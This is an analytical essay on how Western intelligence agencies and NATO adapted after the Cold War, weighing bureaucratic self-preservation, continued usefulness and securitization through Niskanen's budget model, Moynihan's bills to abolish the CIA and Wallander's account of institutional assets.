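# How security agencies found new missions after the Cold War, and what an AI safety body might do if its threat receded

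## What the agencies lost when the Cold War ended

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. It left the West with large permanent institutions: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its sister agencies, big American forces in Europe, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of North American and European countries pledged to defend one another. When the Soviet Union dissolved, these institutions lost the enemy they had spent four decades preparing to face. Most survived, and during the 1990s they took on work against drug trafficking, terrorism, economic espionage and organised crime, as well as "out of area" operations, NATO's term for those outside the territory its members have pledged to defend.

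Scholars and politicians have disagreed ever since about why. Their disagreement is relevant to AI safety bodies, a much newer kind of institution that governments set up to assess or reduce serious dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. If those dangers receded, such a body would face the choice that the CIA, NATO and Britain's MI5 faced in 1991.

### From the Berlin Wall to September 2001

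- November 1989: East Germany opens the Berlin Wall. Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe within weeks.
- October 1990: East and West Germany unite.
- July 1991: The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance with Eastern Europe, dissolves.
- 15 November 1991: President George H. W. Bush (1991), in *National Security Review 29*, orders the American intelligence agencies to rethink their purpose.
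- 25 December 1991: The Soviet Union formally dissolves.
- January 1992: The Federal Bureau of Investigation, or FBI, moves 300 agents from catching spies to violent crime.
- October 1992: MI5 takes over from the London police the lead in intelligence work against the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, in mainland Britain.
- December 1995: NATO sends a large ground force to Bosnia.
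- August 1998: Al-Qaeda bombs the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.
- March to June 1999: NATO bombs Serbia over Kosovo.
- 11 September 2001: Al-Qaeda kills almost 3,000 people in the United States.

The historian Christopher Andrew, in *Since the Cold War*, dates the IRA handover to October 1991, but Stella Rimington dates it to 1992 in *Intelligence, security and the law* (1994), a lecture she gave while running MI5. Her year must be right, because Kenneth Clarke announced the change as Home Secretary and took that office only in April 1992.

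Some services had also begun shifting to new work before the Cold War ended. MI5 set up a counter-terrorism branch in 1984, according to Andrew's *Terrorist threat in the 1980s*. That was five years before the Berlin Wall fell, so the fall cannot explain all of MI5's turn to counter-terrorism.

### How much of the work depended on the Soviet bloc

The American intelligence community includes the CIA, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. During the Cold War, its satellites photographed Soviet submarines, missile silos and bombers. *Intelligence Issues for Congress* (Best, 2001) describes this programme as perhaps the greatest achievement of American intelligence. CIA officers posing as diplomats cultivated Soviet officials at receptions, and listening posts in Germany picked up Warsaw Pact military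 traffic. *C.I.A. Casting About for New Missions* (Sciolino, 1992) reports that the CIA also ran clandestine military operations against the Soviet Union or its proxies in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia.

An often-repeated kind of figure for the Soviet share of intelligence resources also comes from Elaine Sciolino's February 1992 article in the New York Times. She wrote that few if any CIA officials agreed that the agencies still needed to put 60 percent of their resources into the Soviet threat. The figure is hers, and she named no source for it. Robert Gates, who as Director of Central Intelligence headed the CIA and oversaw the rest of the intelligence community, gave Congress his own figures at a joint hearing on 1 April 1992. The hearing record, published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as *S. 2198 and S. 421 to Reorganize the United States Intelligence Community* (1993),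 puts the Soviet share at 58 percent in 1980 and 50 percent in fiscal year 1990. Gates said it would now drop to 34 percent, with the CIA's own share below 15 percent. Sixty percent is therefore about right for the peak but too high for the end of the Cold War.

Gates's figures deserve some caution too. He offered them to rebut the impression that his agencies were "searching eagerly for new missions", which gave him a reason to prefer a low number, and the detailed budget was secret. He also spoke of the Soviet Union alone, so the other half may include work on Poland or East Germany. His emphasis had been different in December 1991, when he told his own staff that the Soviet threat and the Cold War still underpinned "our strategy, our budget and our thinking", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Races to Assess the Soviet Collapse* (1991). The two statements are compatible, because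 an organisation can spend half its money on one country and still let that country shape how it thinks about everything else.

The FBI depended far less on the Soviet bloc. Its counterintelligence agents watched embassies and hunted foreign spies inside the United States, but most of the bureau investigated ordinary federal crime. In January 1992 it moved about a fifth of its counterintelligence agents off that work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barr to Detail Plan to Shift FBI Resources* (1992), which put the bureau's total at some 10,350 agents. That implies that roughly 1,500 agents, or one in seven, had been working against spies of every nationality. Wayne Gilbert, who ran the bureau's intelligence division, told Sciolino that he had seen no marked fall in Russian spying. The later arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent accused of spying first for the Soviet Union and then for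 Russia, also suggests that the old threat had not gone away.

A percentage means less for the armed forces. The United States kept about 300,000 troops in Europe in the late 1980s, most of them in West Germany, to stop a Soviet advance. Its navy tracked Soviet submarines, and its nuclear forces aimed mainly at Soviet targets. But the same services had fought in Korea and Vietnam, and in early 1991 they fought Iraq, partly with equipment designed for a war in Europe. NATO had no such second mission. In forty years it had never fought a war as an alliance, and its planning centred on what the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 1999-2000* (2000) called the "fixed defensive line" of the Cold War.

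In Britain, MI5 works against spies and terrorists at home, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) runs agents abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. According to Andrew's *The later Cold War*, MI5 put 52 percent of its resources into counter-espionage in 1974, 28 percent into counter-subversion (watching people it suspected of wanting to overthrow parliamentary democracy) and 7.5 percent into counter-terrorism. By 1994, Rimington reported, the share of effort on terrorism had doubled in four years and resources for counter-espionage had halved. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Russia Report*, a parliamentary inquiry, GCHQ devoted an even larger share of its effort, 70 percent, to the Soviet bloc at the height of the Cold War, but only 16 percent to Russia by 2000.

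The German services lost their enemy in the most literal sense. The Federal Intelligence Service (BND) had spied on East Germany and the Soviet troops stationed there. The domestic service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, had hunted agents of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. By the end of 1990 neither the Stasi nor East Germany existed, and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994.

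Besides a target, the agencies lost a shared understanding of why their work was needed. Stephen Lander, who led MI5 until 2002, recalled that during the Cold War the service's daily work "did not engage ministerial attention at all". In a passage quoted in MI5's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat*, he explained that ministers had no need to follow the details of vetting and visas because everyone understood the strategic threat behind them. After 1991 nobody could take that understanding for granted. An agency that proposed to work on drugs or toxic waste had to explain why the work was needed and why that agency should do it.

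### A polio charity and five terms

A founding threat is the danger that led a government or a group of founders to create a body, or that accounts for most of its funding. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or government gives a body. People often confuse the two, but the difference mattered in 1991 because most mandates did not name the Soviet Union and so did not lapse when it collapsed. The Security Service Act 1989, quoted in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Russia Report* (2021), tells MI5 to protect national security against "threats from espionage, terrorism and sabotage", among other things, without mentioning Moscow. The treaty that founded NATO names no adversary either. David Boren, who chaired the Senate committee before which Gates appeared, complained that the basic American intelligence law was vague.

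Three more terms describe what a body may do once its founding threat weakens. A medical charity shows the differences between them better than a spy agency does, because nothing about it is secret. In September 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt expressed concern over epidemics of polio, or infantile paralysis, in many American cities (National Archives, *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis*, 1937). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began work in 1938 and recruited thousands of volunteers, whom David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied in *The Volunteers* (1957). e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the question that the foundation's success raised, which was what would become of the volunteers' energy and devotion once the job was done.

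By then the question was urgent. On 12 April 1955 the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, announced victory over polio with the Salk vaccine. Mary Lasker, a health campaigner, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that O'Connor talked at the time about turning to mental health. He chose arthritis and birth defects instead. Lasker thought this was a great shame and could not say what had changed his mind. The charity, now called the March of Dimes, dates its work on birth defects from 1958.

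This is goal succession, in which a body adopts a new purpose after achieving the old one or after the old one has lost its point. Mission creep is the gradual extension of a body's work beyond its given purpose, whether or not that purpose still stands. If the foundation had drifted into arthritis research in the 1940s, while the polio wards were full, that would have been mission creep, not goal succession. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence warrants. The foundation would have done this if it had told donors in 1965 that polio threatened their children as much as it had in 1950. Taking up birth defects involved no such claim. Goal succession and threat inflation can each occur without the other.

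The comparison is limited because donors who disliked the O'Connor foundation's choice of a new disease could stop giving, whereas taxpayers cannot stop funding the CIA. The CIA can also tap telephones, which no charity can do.

### Three explanations, and how to test them

One explanation is that agencies looked for new threats because they needed them to keep their budgets, jobs and standing. Another is that governments kept the agencies because their skills, rules and equipment were still useful for other tasks. A third is that problems such as drugs became security matters when officials described them that way and an audience agreed, which scholars call securitization.

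People at the time already interpreted the same facts in opposite ways. In Sciolino's article, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan dismisses the CIA's new subjects as "organizational maintenance", while John Helgerson, the agency's head of analysis, says that finding a mission is a "non-problem" because so many people in government are asking for so much.

The agencies' survival doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. The polio charity fits at least two of them. O'Connor seems to have decided to continue before he knew what the charity would do next, which looks like self-preservation, but he also had a national network of volunteers and donors that would have been wasteful to disband. An agency may also last simply because nobody gets round to abolishing it, since that takes a law and a political fight, while keeping it under a vague mandate requires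 no action. Its work can also change while its name stays the same, as MI5's largely did between 1974 and 1994.

Better evidence has to come from how the agencies got their new missions, starting with who proposed them. If an agency proposed the mission and its political masters merely consented, that suggests self-preservation, whereas a request that came first from presidents, ministers or other departments suggests the agency was still useful. A signature is poor evidence of who proposed a mission. Bush signed National Security Review 29, which asked some 20 departments and agencies what intelligence they would need up to 2005. Yet at the April 1992 hearing Senator Frank Murkowski, who admired Gates, said he had "persuaded our President" to issue it. An agency head may properly prompt a request that he then answers, but that request is not independent of the agency.

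The IRA was plainly a real danger. By Andrew's count, it never attacked in Britain on more than four days in any year between 1977 and 1989, but it attacked on 19 days in 1990 and on 47 in 1992. MI5 therefore did not invent its new work, but it was not necessarily the only agency that could do it. The Metropolitan Police Special Branch had held the job since 1883 and lost it only because the government judged that MI5 would do better. A danger may also be real without being new. The House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) records a debate in which one member said "There are no new threats", only a large reduction in the old one. On that view, terrorism justified having intelligence agencies but not keeping them at their Cold War size.

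The remaining test is what happened to money, staff and legal powers. If the agencies were preserving themselves, budgets and staff numbers should have held up while their stated purpose changed. If usefulness decided the outcome, the parts that no longer had a use should have shrunk, starting with the listening posts in Germany. Securitization should show most clearly in legal powers, such as new authority to search or intercept, which can grow even while budgets fall. By 2001 the American agencies had reportedly shrunk by about 30 percent. These cuts are better evidence about the agencies' influence than about whether they acted for their own benefit, because an agency can try to save itself and fail.

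## The view that agencies sought new threats in order to survive

The self-preservation view holds that when an agency loses its enemy, most of its leaders, staff and contractors still want it to continue. This doesn't require anyone to lie. People who have spent their careers watching for danger go on noticing dangers, and the branches that survive are those whose managers argue well for new tasks. After a few budget rounds the agency has a new purpose, even if nobody set out to invent one.

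The economist William Niskanen gave this idea its most precise form. He published a short version, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, and then a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that officials looked after themselves, at a time when, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), economists usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures.

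### The budget-maximising bureau

In Niskanen's model, the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get. Niskanen argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, and that even an official who only wants to improve the world needs money to do it. The bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a whole budget instead of selling its work by the unit, much like a monopolist who makes a customer an all-or-nothing offer. Niskanen thought the Department of Defense was a pure case of this arrangement.

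The bureau can also take advantage of knowing what its work costs when the legislature does not, as the economist David Friedman describes in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. It finds the largest output it can produce for just under what that output is worth to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of producing any less.

Suppose the sponsor values Q units of output at aQ − bQ². Here a is roughly the value of the first unit, and b sets how fast the value of further units falls. For a security agency, a depends on how much danger the sponsor believes it faces. Each unit costs c to produce.

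An efficient sponsor would stop buying when the value of one more unit, a − 2bQ, fell to its cost, c, which happens at Q = (a − c)/2b. The bureau expands further, because it can ask for the full value of the programme, aQ − bQ², as long as that covers its costs, cQ. The two amounts are equal at Q = (a − c)/b, twice the efficient output. At that point the sponsor pays exactly what the work is worth and is no better off than if the bureau did not exist.

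This formula holds when a is at most 2c. Above that point, the sponsor's valuation peaks before costs use up the budget, so the bureau stops at an output of a/2b with a larger budget than it needs. Niskanen called the surplus "fat" and warned analysts not to expect the bureau's help in finding it.

With b = 1 and c = 12, the loss and partial replacement of a founding threat look like this:

| Situation | a | Efficient output | Bureau's output | Bureau's budget |
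|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding threat at full strength | 20 | 4 | 8 | 96 |
| Lesser threat | 14 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Lesser threat plus a new mission | 18 | 3 | 6 | 72 |

A 30 percent fall in *a* cuts the budget by three quarters, because output depends on how far *a* exceeds cost, and that margin drops from 8 to 2. The new mission then restores two thirds of the lost budget. With these numbers, each extra point of *a* adds 12 to the budget, so an agency in this position has a very strong reason to look for a new mission.

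The calculation does not depend on whether the sponsor's belief is true. Suppose the new mission is imaginary and the work is still worth what it was at a = 14. A sponsor who believes that a = 18 pays 72 for six units worth 48, and loses 24. The bureau collects 72 whether or not the mission is real. This gives it an incentive to inflate threats, but the fact that an agency gained from a warning does not show that the warning was false.

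Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their bureaus, with help from suppliers, and to talk of military "requirements" that the country must meet whatever the cost. He also thought the main pressure to continue a bureau, or even a war, would come from the bureau and its suppliers, since the public no longer gained anything from it.

### Autonomy and congenial work

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought this picture of officials was too simple. He objected that agencies are not "billiard balls" and that officials with a free choice respond to "the full array of incentives" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, 2012). In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that one of the things officials want is autonomy, the freedom to do the agency's own work without rivals or interference. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, his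 examples include J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI away from drugs and organised crime because he feared the work would corrupt his agents, and the army, which worked in 1947 to turn its air arm into a separate service.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, proposed from the mid-1980s that senior officials care most about the kind of work they do. He argued that they prefer small units, interesting policy questions and working closely with the minister, and will give up a large operational budget to get them. *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, a later summary of this "bureau-shaping" theory, allows that top officials in defence may still supply too much, while those in welfare may cut too deeply. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the theory in interviews with senior British civil servants. They judged it flawed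 but a significant advance on the theory that officials maximise their budgets.

The three accounts predict different behaviour after 1991. Niskanen's official would accept any mission that came with money. Wilson's would turn down work that brought scandal or a quarrel with another department. Dunleavy's would give up the listening posts in Germany without much regret but fight to keep the analysts who briefed the president. All three officials act in their own interest, so an agency that refused a mission may have done so out of self-interest.

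### Moynihan's attempt to abolish the CIA

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the New York Democrat who dismissed the CIA's new subjects as "organizational maintenance", knew this literature. In a 1997 lecture he credited Wilson with teaching him the theory of public administration. Senator John Kerry had the lecture printed in the Congressional Record under his *Growing Intelligence Budgets* (1997). Moynihan's phrase covers an organisation's efforts to keep its territory, standing and secrets as well as its money. He said that the intelligence agencies were seeking new missions as old ones faded, which he found "painful to observe".

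He had described the opposite behaviour in an article published in July 1961, which argued that the FBI had stayed away from organised crime because the subject offered it nothing but institutional trouble. Within weeks, he recalled, FBI agents went door to door at the Labor Department, where he worked, warning his colleagues about him. By 1997 he thought the CIA could learn from Hoover's caution. He wanted it to stop working on drug trafficking but considered terrorism and weapons technology proper work for it.

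If organisational maintenance explains both why Hoover refused a mission and why the CIA went looking for one, the theory needs to explain when to expect each. One plausible explanation is that Hoover could turn a mission down because he had Communists to pursue and a Congress that rarely refused him, whereas the CIA of 1992 had lost its main target. Moynihan did not make this argument, and one contrast between two agencies thirty years apart can't establish it.

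Moynihan proposed closing the CIA before the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?* (1991), a New York Times article published that May, he wrote that he had introduced a bill to put the Secretary of State in charge of intelligence. He thought the waning of the Cold War made it possible to ask whether the agency was still needed, but his complaint was that it had been wrong for a quarter of a century on the largest political and economic questions. He repeated the complaint in December 1992, when he told the Washington Post columnist Mary McGrory, for *Terminating the CIA* (1992), that closing the agency would save about $5 billion. The saving would have been smaller if the State Department had continued the CIA's work.

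Moynihan tried again on 4 January 1995 with the *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995*. It called for a plan after one year and the transfer of every function of the CIA and its director to the Secretary of State within two. The Senate referred it to the Select Committee on Intelligence. Neither bill came to a vote, according to *The Case For Abolishing The CIA* (Judis, 2005), and other politicians treated the idea as proof of Moynihan's eccentricity. The Independent reported that the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been spying for Moscow, gave the idea new momentum, but the proposal still did not reach the floor.

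The failure of these bills is weaker evidence for the self-preservation view than it looks. McGrory blamed the senators, saying that Democrats were afraid of seeming soft on national security and that Republicans who distrusted the rest of government were protective of spies. The proposal also had gaps. Judis, who sympathised with it, asked whether diplomats would now run covert operations and who would oversee the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies. The 1995 text would have transferred "all of the functions" of the CIA, including covert action, to the State Department, but it made no provision for the Pentagon's agencies. Moynihan was also proposing to move the CIA's work rather than end it, so much the same people might have gone on studying drugs and proliferation at the State Department.

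Niskanen would probably have disliked the remedy too. He thought merging agencies with similar output reduced competition and protected waste, and he wanted bureaus to compete for one another's work. Moynihan, by contrast, complained in his lecture that half a dozen agencies each now printed their own daily intelligence summary.

### Did the agencies hold the information?

In Niskanen's model, the bureau knows more than its sponsor about what its work costs, but the sponsor can judge for itself what the work is worth. An intelligence agency has a larger advantage because it also writes many of the reports the sponsor uses to judge how much danger there is. The agency can therefore influence how much the sponsor values its work, as well as conceal what the work costs.

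Moynihan's favourite example was the Soviet economy. In 1990 Michael Boskin, the president's chief economic adviser, told senators that Soviet output was about a third of American output, and that the CIA had put it at 51 percent a few years earlier. Moynihan found it hard not to conclude that the agency had acquired "an institutional interest" in a Soviet Union that was catching up. Secrecy made such estimates harder to challenge. Judis cites Moynihan's example of the 1957 Gaither Report, which forecast that the Soviet Union would pull ahead in wealth and arms. The forecast was wrong, but officials trusted it more because it was secret.

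Not all of the CIA's mistakes fit this theory. According to Judis, it underestimated Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes in the late 1980s, and India's nuclear tests in 1998 took it by surprise. An agency looking for threats would have exaggerated both dangers. Moynihan himself conceded that in the early years some outside economists had shared the CIA's view of Soviet growth. Stansfield Turner, who ran the agency under President Carter, gave a more mundane explanation, that individual analysts' doubts disappeared as their reports went up through the bureaucracy. That process could keep a wrong estimate in place for years even if the agency gained nothing from it.

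By 1992, legislators knew without a classified briefing that the Soviet Union no longer existed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Cold War CIA Fighting for Its Future*, written as Robert Gates was about to leave the agency, a congressional source complains that there were more satellites in orbit than anyone knew what to do with, all built to watch the Soviet Union. The agencies had a greater information advantage over Congress on newer subjects, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, where legislators had fewer other sources.

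The agencies also knew more about costs than their critics did. Gates warned that more cuts on the scale of that year's would "dramatically reduce" what American intelligence could do, and that a satellite system, once cut, would take a decade to replace. The head of Friedman's imaginary bureau would have said the same, but so would an honest manager with a tight budget, and few people outside the agencies could have told the two apart. The 1995 *Handbook for Congress* from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, recommended cutting intelligence spending by about a third. Critics could perhaps be no more precise than that while the budget was secret.

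### Did they control the agenda?

Niskanen's result depends on a sponsor who can only accept or refuse an agency's offer, and this premise fits the American case badly. Sciolino reported that Gates planned to present Congress with options for different budgets, like a wedding caterer offering a range of menus. In December 1991 he told his staff that if he didn't specify cuts, Congress would.

In February 1992 the chairmen of the two congressional intelligence committees, David Boren and Dave McCurdy, proposed putting all the agencies under a single director. Boren dismissed anything milder as "nibbling around the edges", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Lawmakers Seek Shake-Up of Spy Agencies*. Gates replied on 1 April that legislation was unnecessary. The only legal change he asked for would, in practice, have let him move money between agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times'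 *Gates Unveils Moderate CIA Reorganization* (1992). Congress still passed a law that year, which the Senate Intelligence Committee describes as the first to set out the roles and authority of the Director of Central Intelligence. The law left out the most drastic proposal, the single new director that Boren and McCurdy had wanted.

Boren, a friend and supporter of Gates, also led Congress in cutting about $1 billion from the intelligence agencies, which left them with some $29 billion for the fiscal year. Dennis DeConcini, his successor as chairman, had wanted to cut another $500 million, but the committee voted that down. Bill Clinton had campaigned on even larger cuts. These negotiations don't show what happened to budgets over the whole decade, but they suggest that Congress wasn't simply paying whatever the agencies demanded.

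Miller and Moe make this objection in theoretical terms in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. When the legislature in their model can bargain, officials who want the biggest possible budget do not necessarily produce too much, and the size of government depends mainly on the legislature. Niskanen had seen part of the problem himself, as his book first treats sponsors as passive but later lets them pursue their own interests.

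### Did they want larger budgets?

Gates did not want a smaller CIA. He told Congress that the remaining threats were "a reality, not a phantom", and Senator Bob Kerrey answered that he saw nothing comparable to the Soviet Union. In a speech in Dallas during his last weeks in office, Gates argued that none of America's five major wars of the century had been against the Soviet Union, and that three had been in poorer countries. This was a striking change of emphasis from the head of an agency that had spent four decades on Moscow, and it is the best evidence that officials were looking for new threats. But William Colby, a former CIA chief who no longer had a budget to defend, appeared in a television commercial to say that the military threat was far smaller and that the country should halve its military spending.

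Even so, resisting a cut is a more modest aim than maximising a budget, and officials did not accept every mission they were offered. Gates refused to spy on foreign companies for the benefit of American ones, although some members of Congress thought limited spying might be worthwhile. The Pentagon was slow to take on counter-drug work. This reluctance fits Wilson's account better than Niskanen's. But Gates also defended expensive satellites, which Niskanen's theory explains better than Dunleavy's, because Dunleavy's suggests that a director would sacrifice hardware first.

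People who believe that the armed forces went looking for enemies like to quote General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer. "I'm running out of demons," he told the Army Times in April 1991. "I'm running out of villains." He said he was down to Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung, the rulers of Cuba and North Korea. Out of context, this sounds as if Powell needed a new enemy to justify keeping his army.

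Powell was explaining why it was safe to spend less. The Seattle Times' *Powell* reported that he was supporting a plan, drawn up before the Gulf War, to cut the military budget by 3 percent in each of the next five years, or about 14 percent in all. He added that he would be very surprised to see another Iraq, since few countries had tens of billions of dollars to spend on weapons. He probably would not have volunteered this if he had been trying to frighten Congress into spending more.

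The remark still doesn't show that Powell was indifferent to the size of his forces. After the cuts he expected to keep 1.5 million people in uniform, 12 army divisions and about 435 ships. Some analysts in Washington thought his reasoning justified much deeper cuts, and accepting a moderate cut can help to prevent a drastic one. Later that year he told the Christian Science Monitor, for *The World Through Colin Powell's Eyes*, that he was under pressure from both sides. On the first morning of the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, his fax machine filled with complaints that he had cut too fast. A few days later, after the coup had failed, people were faxing to ask why he wasn't cutting more.

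## The view that governments kept institutions that were still useful

The people who sent Powell those faxes were arguing about how large an army the country needed. Officials who defended the intelligence agencies and NATO likewise wanted their institutions judged by what governments still needed from them. They argued that the Soviet Union had never been the agencies' only subject, and that using the skills and equipment governments had paid for during the Cold War to do other work would be cheaper than starting from scratch.

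### What 20 departments said they needed

Robert Gates's best evidence was National Security Review 29, a survey that President George H. W. Bush ordered in November 1991, reportedly at Gates's urging. Bush sent the order to 20 senior officials, including the secretaries of agriculture and transportation and the heads of NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. He told policy officials to answer for themselves and leave their departments' intelligence units out of the first round. They had to list the intelligence they needed and any they were receiving but could do without. Once the White House had settled on a single set of priorities, Gates was to compare his resources with it, identify any that no longer served a priority, and propose alternative budgets by 20 March 1992.

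This was a reasonable way to find out whether the agencies were still useful, but some of the questions were leading. Bush asked whether departments would need more information on the environment, global health and shortages of resources such as water, which could prompt officials to ask the CIA about subjects they had never thought of raising with it. But he also warned that the agencies were already coping with everything from economic competitiveness to AIDS, and that without clear priorities they would spread themselves too thin.

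In a speech in Detroit that April, Gates said that nearly 40 percent of the new requirements were economic. Kober (1992) quoted the figure in *The CIA as Economic Spy*, a paper for the Cato Institute, but thought the method behind it was suspect because departments did not pay for intelligence and so had no reason to ask for less of it. He would have asked them what intelligence they were willing to pay for out of their existing budgets. This problem differs from the one in Niskanen's model, in which the agency knows the cost and hides it, because here the departments requesting intelligence never had to consider its cost.

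Bush's order did ask departments what they could give up, but they got nothing in return for giving anything up, so the question was unlikely to produce many offers. A better objection to charging departments for intelligence is that warning of a war benefits the whole government, so each department would have had reason to wait for another to pay for it. Kober himself thought the CIA should look into cases like the alleged diversion of American farm credits to weapons purchases in Iraq before the Gulf War. The Department of Agriculture ran that credit programme, and it seems very unlikely that it would have paid the CIA to investigate whether the programme had helped to arm Iraq.

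So the survey is decent evidence that departments wanted intelligence on many subjects besides the Soviet Union, but poor evidence of how badly they wanted it.

### Woolsey's snakes and the Aspin-Brown Commission

President Clinton chose James Woolsey, a lawyer and arms-control negotiator who had never worked for the CIA, to succeed Gates. At his Senate confirmation hearing in February 1993, Woolsey argued that the end of the Cold War had not reduced the need for intelligence. In his written statement, which the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted, he said that America had "slain a large dragon" but now lived in "a jungle filled with a bewildering variety of poisonous snakes". He added that the dragon had in many ways been easier to keep track of.

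In his famous image, Woolsey was comparing how hard the dangers were to watch, not how much harm they could do. Many small dangers may well take as much work to track as one big one. A legislator could accept that and still answer that small dangers do not justify as much work.

In the hearing record published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, senators were already divided along these lines before Woolsey spoke. One asked whether he would "seek new missions to justify old budgets". Slade Gorton of Washington wondered whether less secret bodies could do some of the CIA's work better. Bob Kerrey wanted the agencies to separate problems that threatened the United States from those that were merely troubling, and he expected Woolsey to lead "balanced, measured reductions". John Glenn of Ohio, by contrast, said that the country now had 15 places to monitor instead of one, and that he had dissented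 from the previous year's intelligence budget because he wanted a bigger one. Because Glenn had no job at the CIA to protect, his speech is a small piece of evidence that some of the demand for more intelligence came from outside the agencies.

Congress later set up a commission to review the whole intelligence system. Two former secretaries of defense led it, Les Aspin until his death in 1995 and then Harold Brown. In *The Role of Intelligence*, a chapter of its 1996 report, the commission rejected the charge that the agencies were looking for new missions to justify their existence. It found that priorities had shifted substantially away from Cold War targets but that the core missions had "remained relatively constant".

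Whether that is true depends on how broadly one defines a mission. The commission's list includes "support to American diplomacy" and "support to military operations", which together could cover almost any work. Under such broad labels, an agency could switch from counting Soviet missiles to tracking cocaine and still have the same mission. The commission's detailed evidence is more persuasive than its main claim. It noted that the agencies had been particularly active against terrorism, drugs, weapons proliferation and organised crime for the past ten years, which means this work began before the Soviet Union collapsed. Covert action, driven largely by the superpower struggle, had shrunk substantially. American troops had gone abroad far more often since the Cold War than during it, to places such as Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti, and their commanders needed intelligence about conditions there.

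The commission also thought the agencies should decline some work. Intelligence analysts admitted that about 95 percent of their economic analysis now came from open sources, and some recipients complained that it added little to what they already knew. The commission suggested that the agencies might do less of it, and it generally wanted them to refuse requests when secret information would make only a marginal difference.

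This is the most practical answer to Kober, because if customers do not pay, somebody has to tell them no. But the commission found that analysts and their customers were settling such questions case by case. Its rule still relied on the agencies to refuse many of the requests themselves, and an agency with a shrinking budget is not the best judge of which ones to refuse.

### Why scholars expected NATO to dissolve

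NATO is a better test because some scholars had made a clear prediction beforehand. Realists, who explain international politics by the power of states and the threats they face, think states form alliances to combine their strength against a common enemy. Once the enemy is gone, members have no reason to accept the burdens of the alliance. *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (Wallander 2000) cites John Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz among the many scholars who predicted NATO's demise in the early 1990s. The Warsaw Pact had just dissolved, though its members had not joined freely.

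NATO had 16 members in 1991. By the spring of 1999 it had 19 and was fighting a war.

McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, concludes that NATO's members kept it because it was part of a much broader relationship among them, covering many issues besides defence. NATO's staff had every reason to want to keep their headquarters in Brussels and their military command elsewhere in Belgium. McCalla accepts that organisations have strong survival instincts but points out that NATO survives only as long as its members wish it to. It cannot raise taxes and has hardly any forces of its own. Its council decides by consensus, and a member can leave on a year's notice. NATO's staff could not have kept it going after an American withdrawal, whereas the CIA could survive a hostile senator because closing it took an act of Congress.

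### General and specific assets

Wallander tried to work out which institutions adapt and which do not. Other scholars had argued that institutions persist because running an old one is easier than building a new one. She thought this argument could explain the survival of almost any institution, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an institution was worth preserving just because somebody preserved it. The Warsaw Pact had also been hard to build, but it was dissolved in 1991.

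Her answer depends on an institution's assets, meaning its rules, norms and procedures and the military arrangements that go with them. A specific asset works very well for one relationship, place or purpose, but loses much of its value when that job disappears. A general asset can do many jobs but is usually less effective at any one of them. Her example is the American navy in the western Pacific. Its bases there were specific assets, because after the Cold War they would be useful only if a new danger, such as China, arose within reach. Its aircraft carriers were general assets, because they could sail elsewhere.

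NATO's heavy forces in West Germany were specific to the Soviet threat, as were its plans to escalate to nuclear war if those forces were losing. NATO could use its council, committees and joint military command for other purposes too. A third group of assets had little to do with the Soviet Union, because they dealt with the members' mistrust of one another, above all of West Germany. When West Germany joined in 1955, it agreed to have no general staff of its own, which in effect put its army under NATO's supreme commander. Multinational commands and civilian control of the armed forces also addressed this mistrust.

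Wallander drew testable predictions from this argument. She expected NATO to be getting rid of the assets it had built against the Soviet threat, using its general assets on new problems, and basing its innovations on the methods it had used to manage mistrust. Evidence that NATO had survived by finding new uses for its anti-Soviet assets would count against her argument.

The table sets her classification beside what happened in the 1990s, using her figures.

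| Asset | What it suited | What happened after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Large forces close to the front line | The Soviet threat only | American troops in Europe fell from 325,000 to 100,000, and European members cut more than 500,000 |
| Nuclear weapons based in Europe | The Soviet threat only | Numbers fell by 80 percent |
| High readiness | The Soviet threat only | In 1990, 70 to 90 percent of units could move within two days; by 1999, 35 to 60 percent could move within thirty |
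| Council and committees | Many tasks | Stayed, and authorised the new operations |
| Joint military command | Many tasks | Went from 65 headquarters to 20, and ran the force in Bosnia |
| Multinational commands, civilian control of the military | Mistrust among members | Spread to new members and partner countries |

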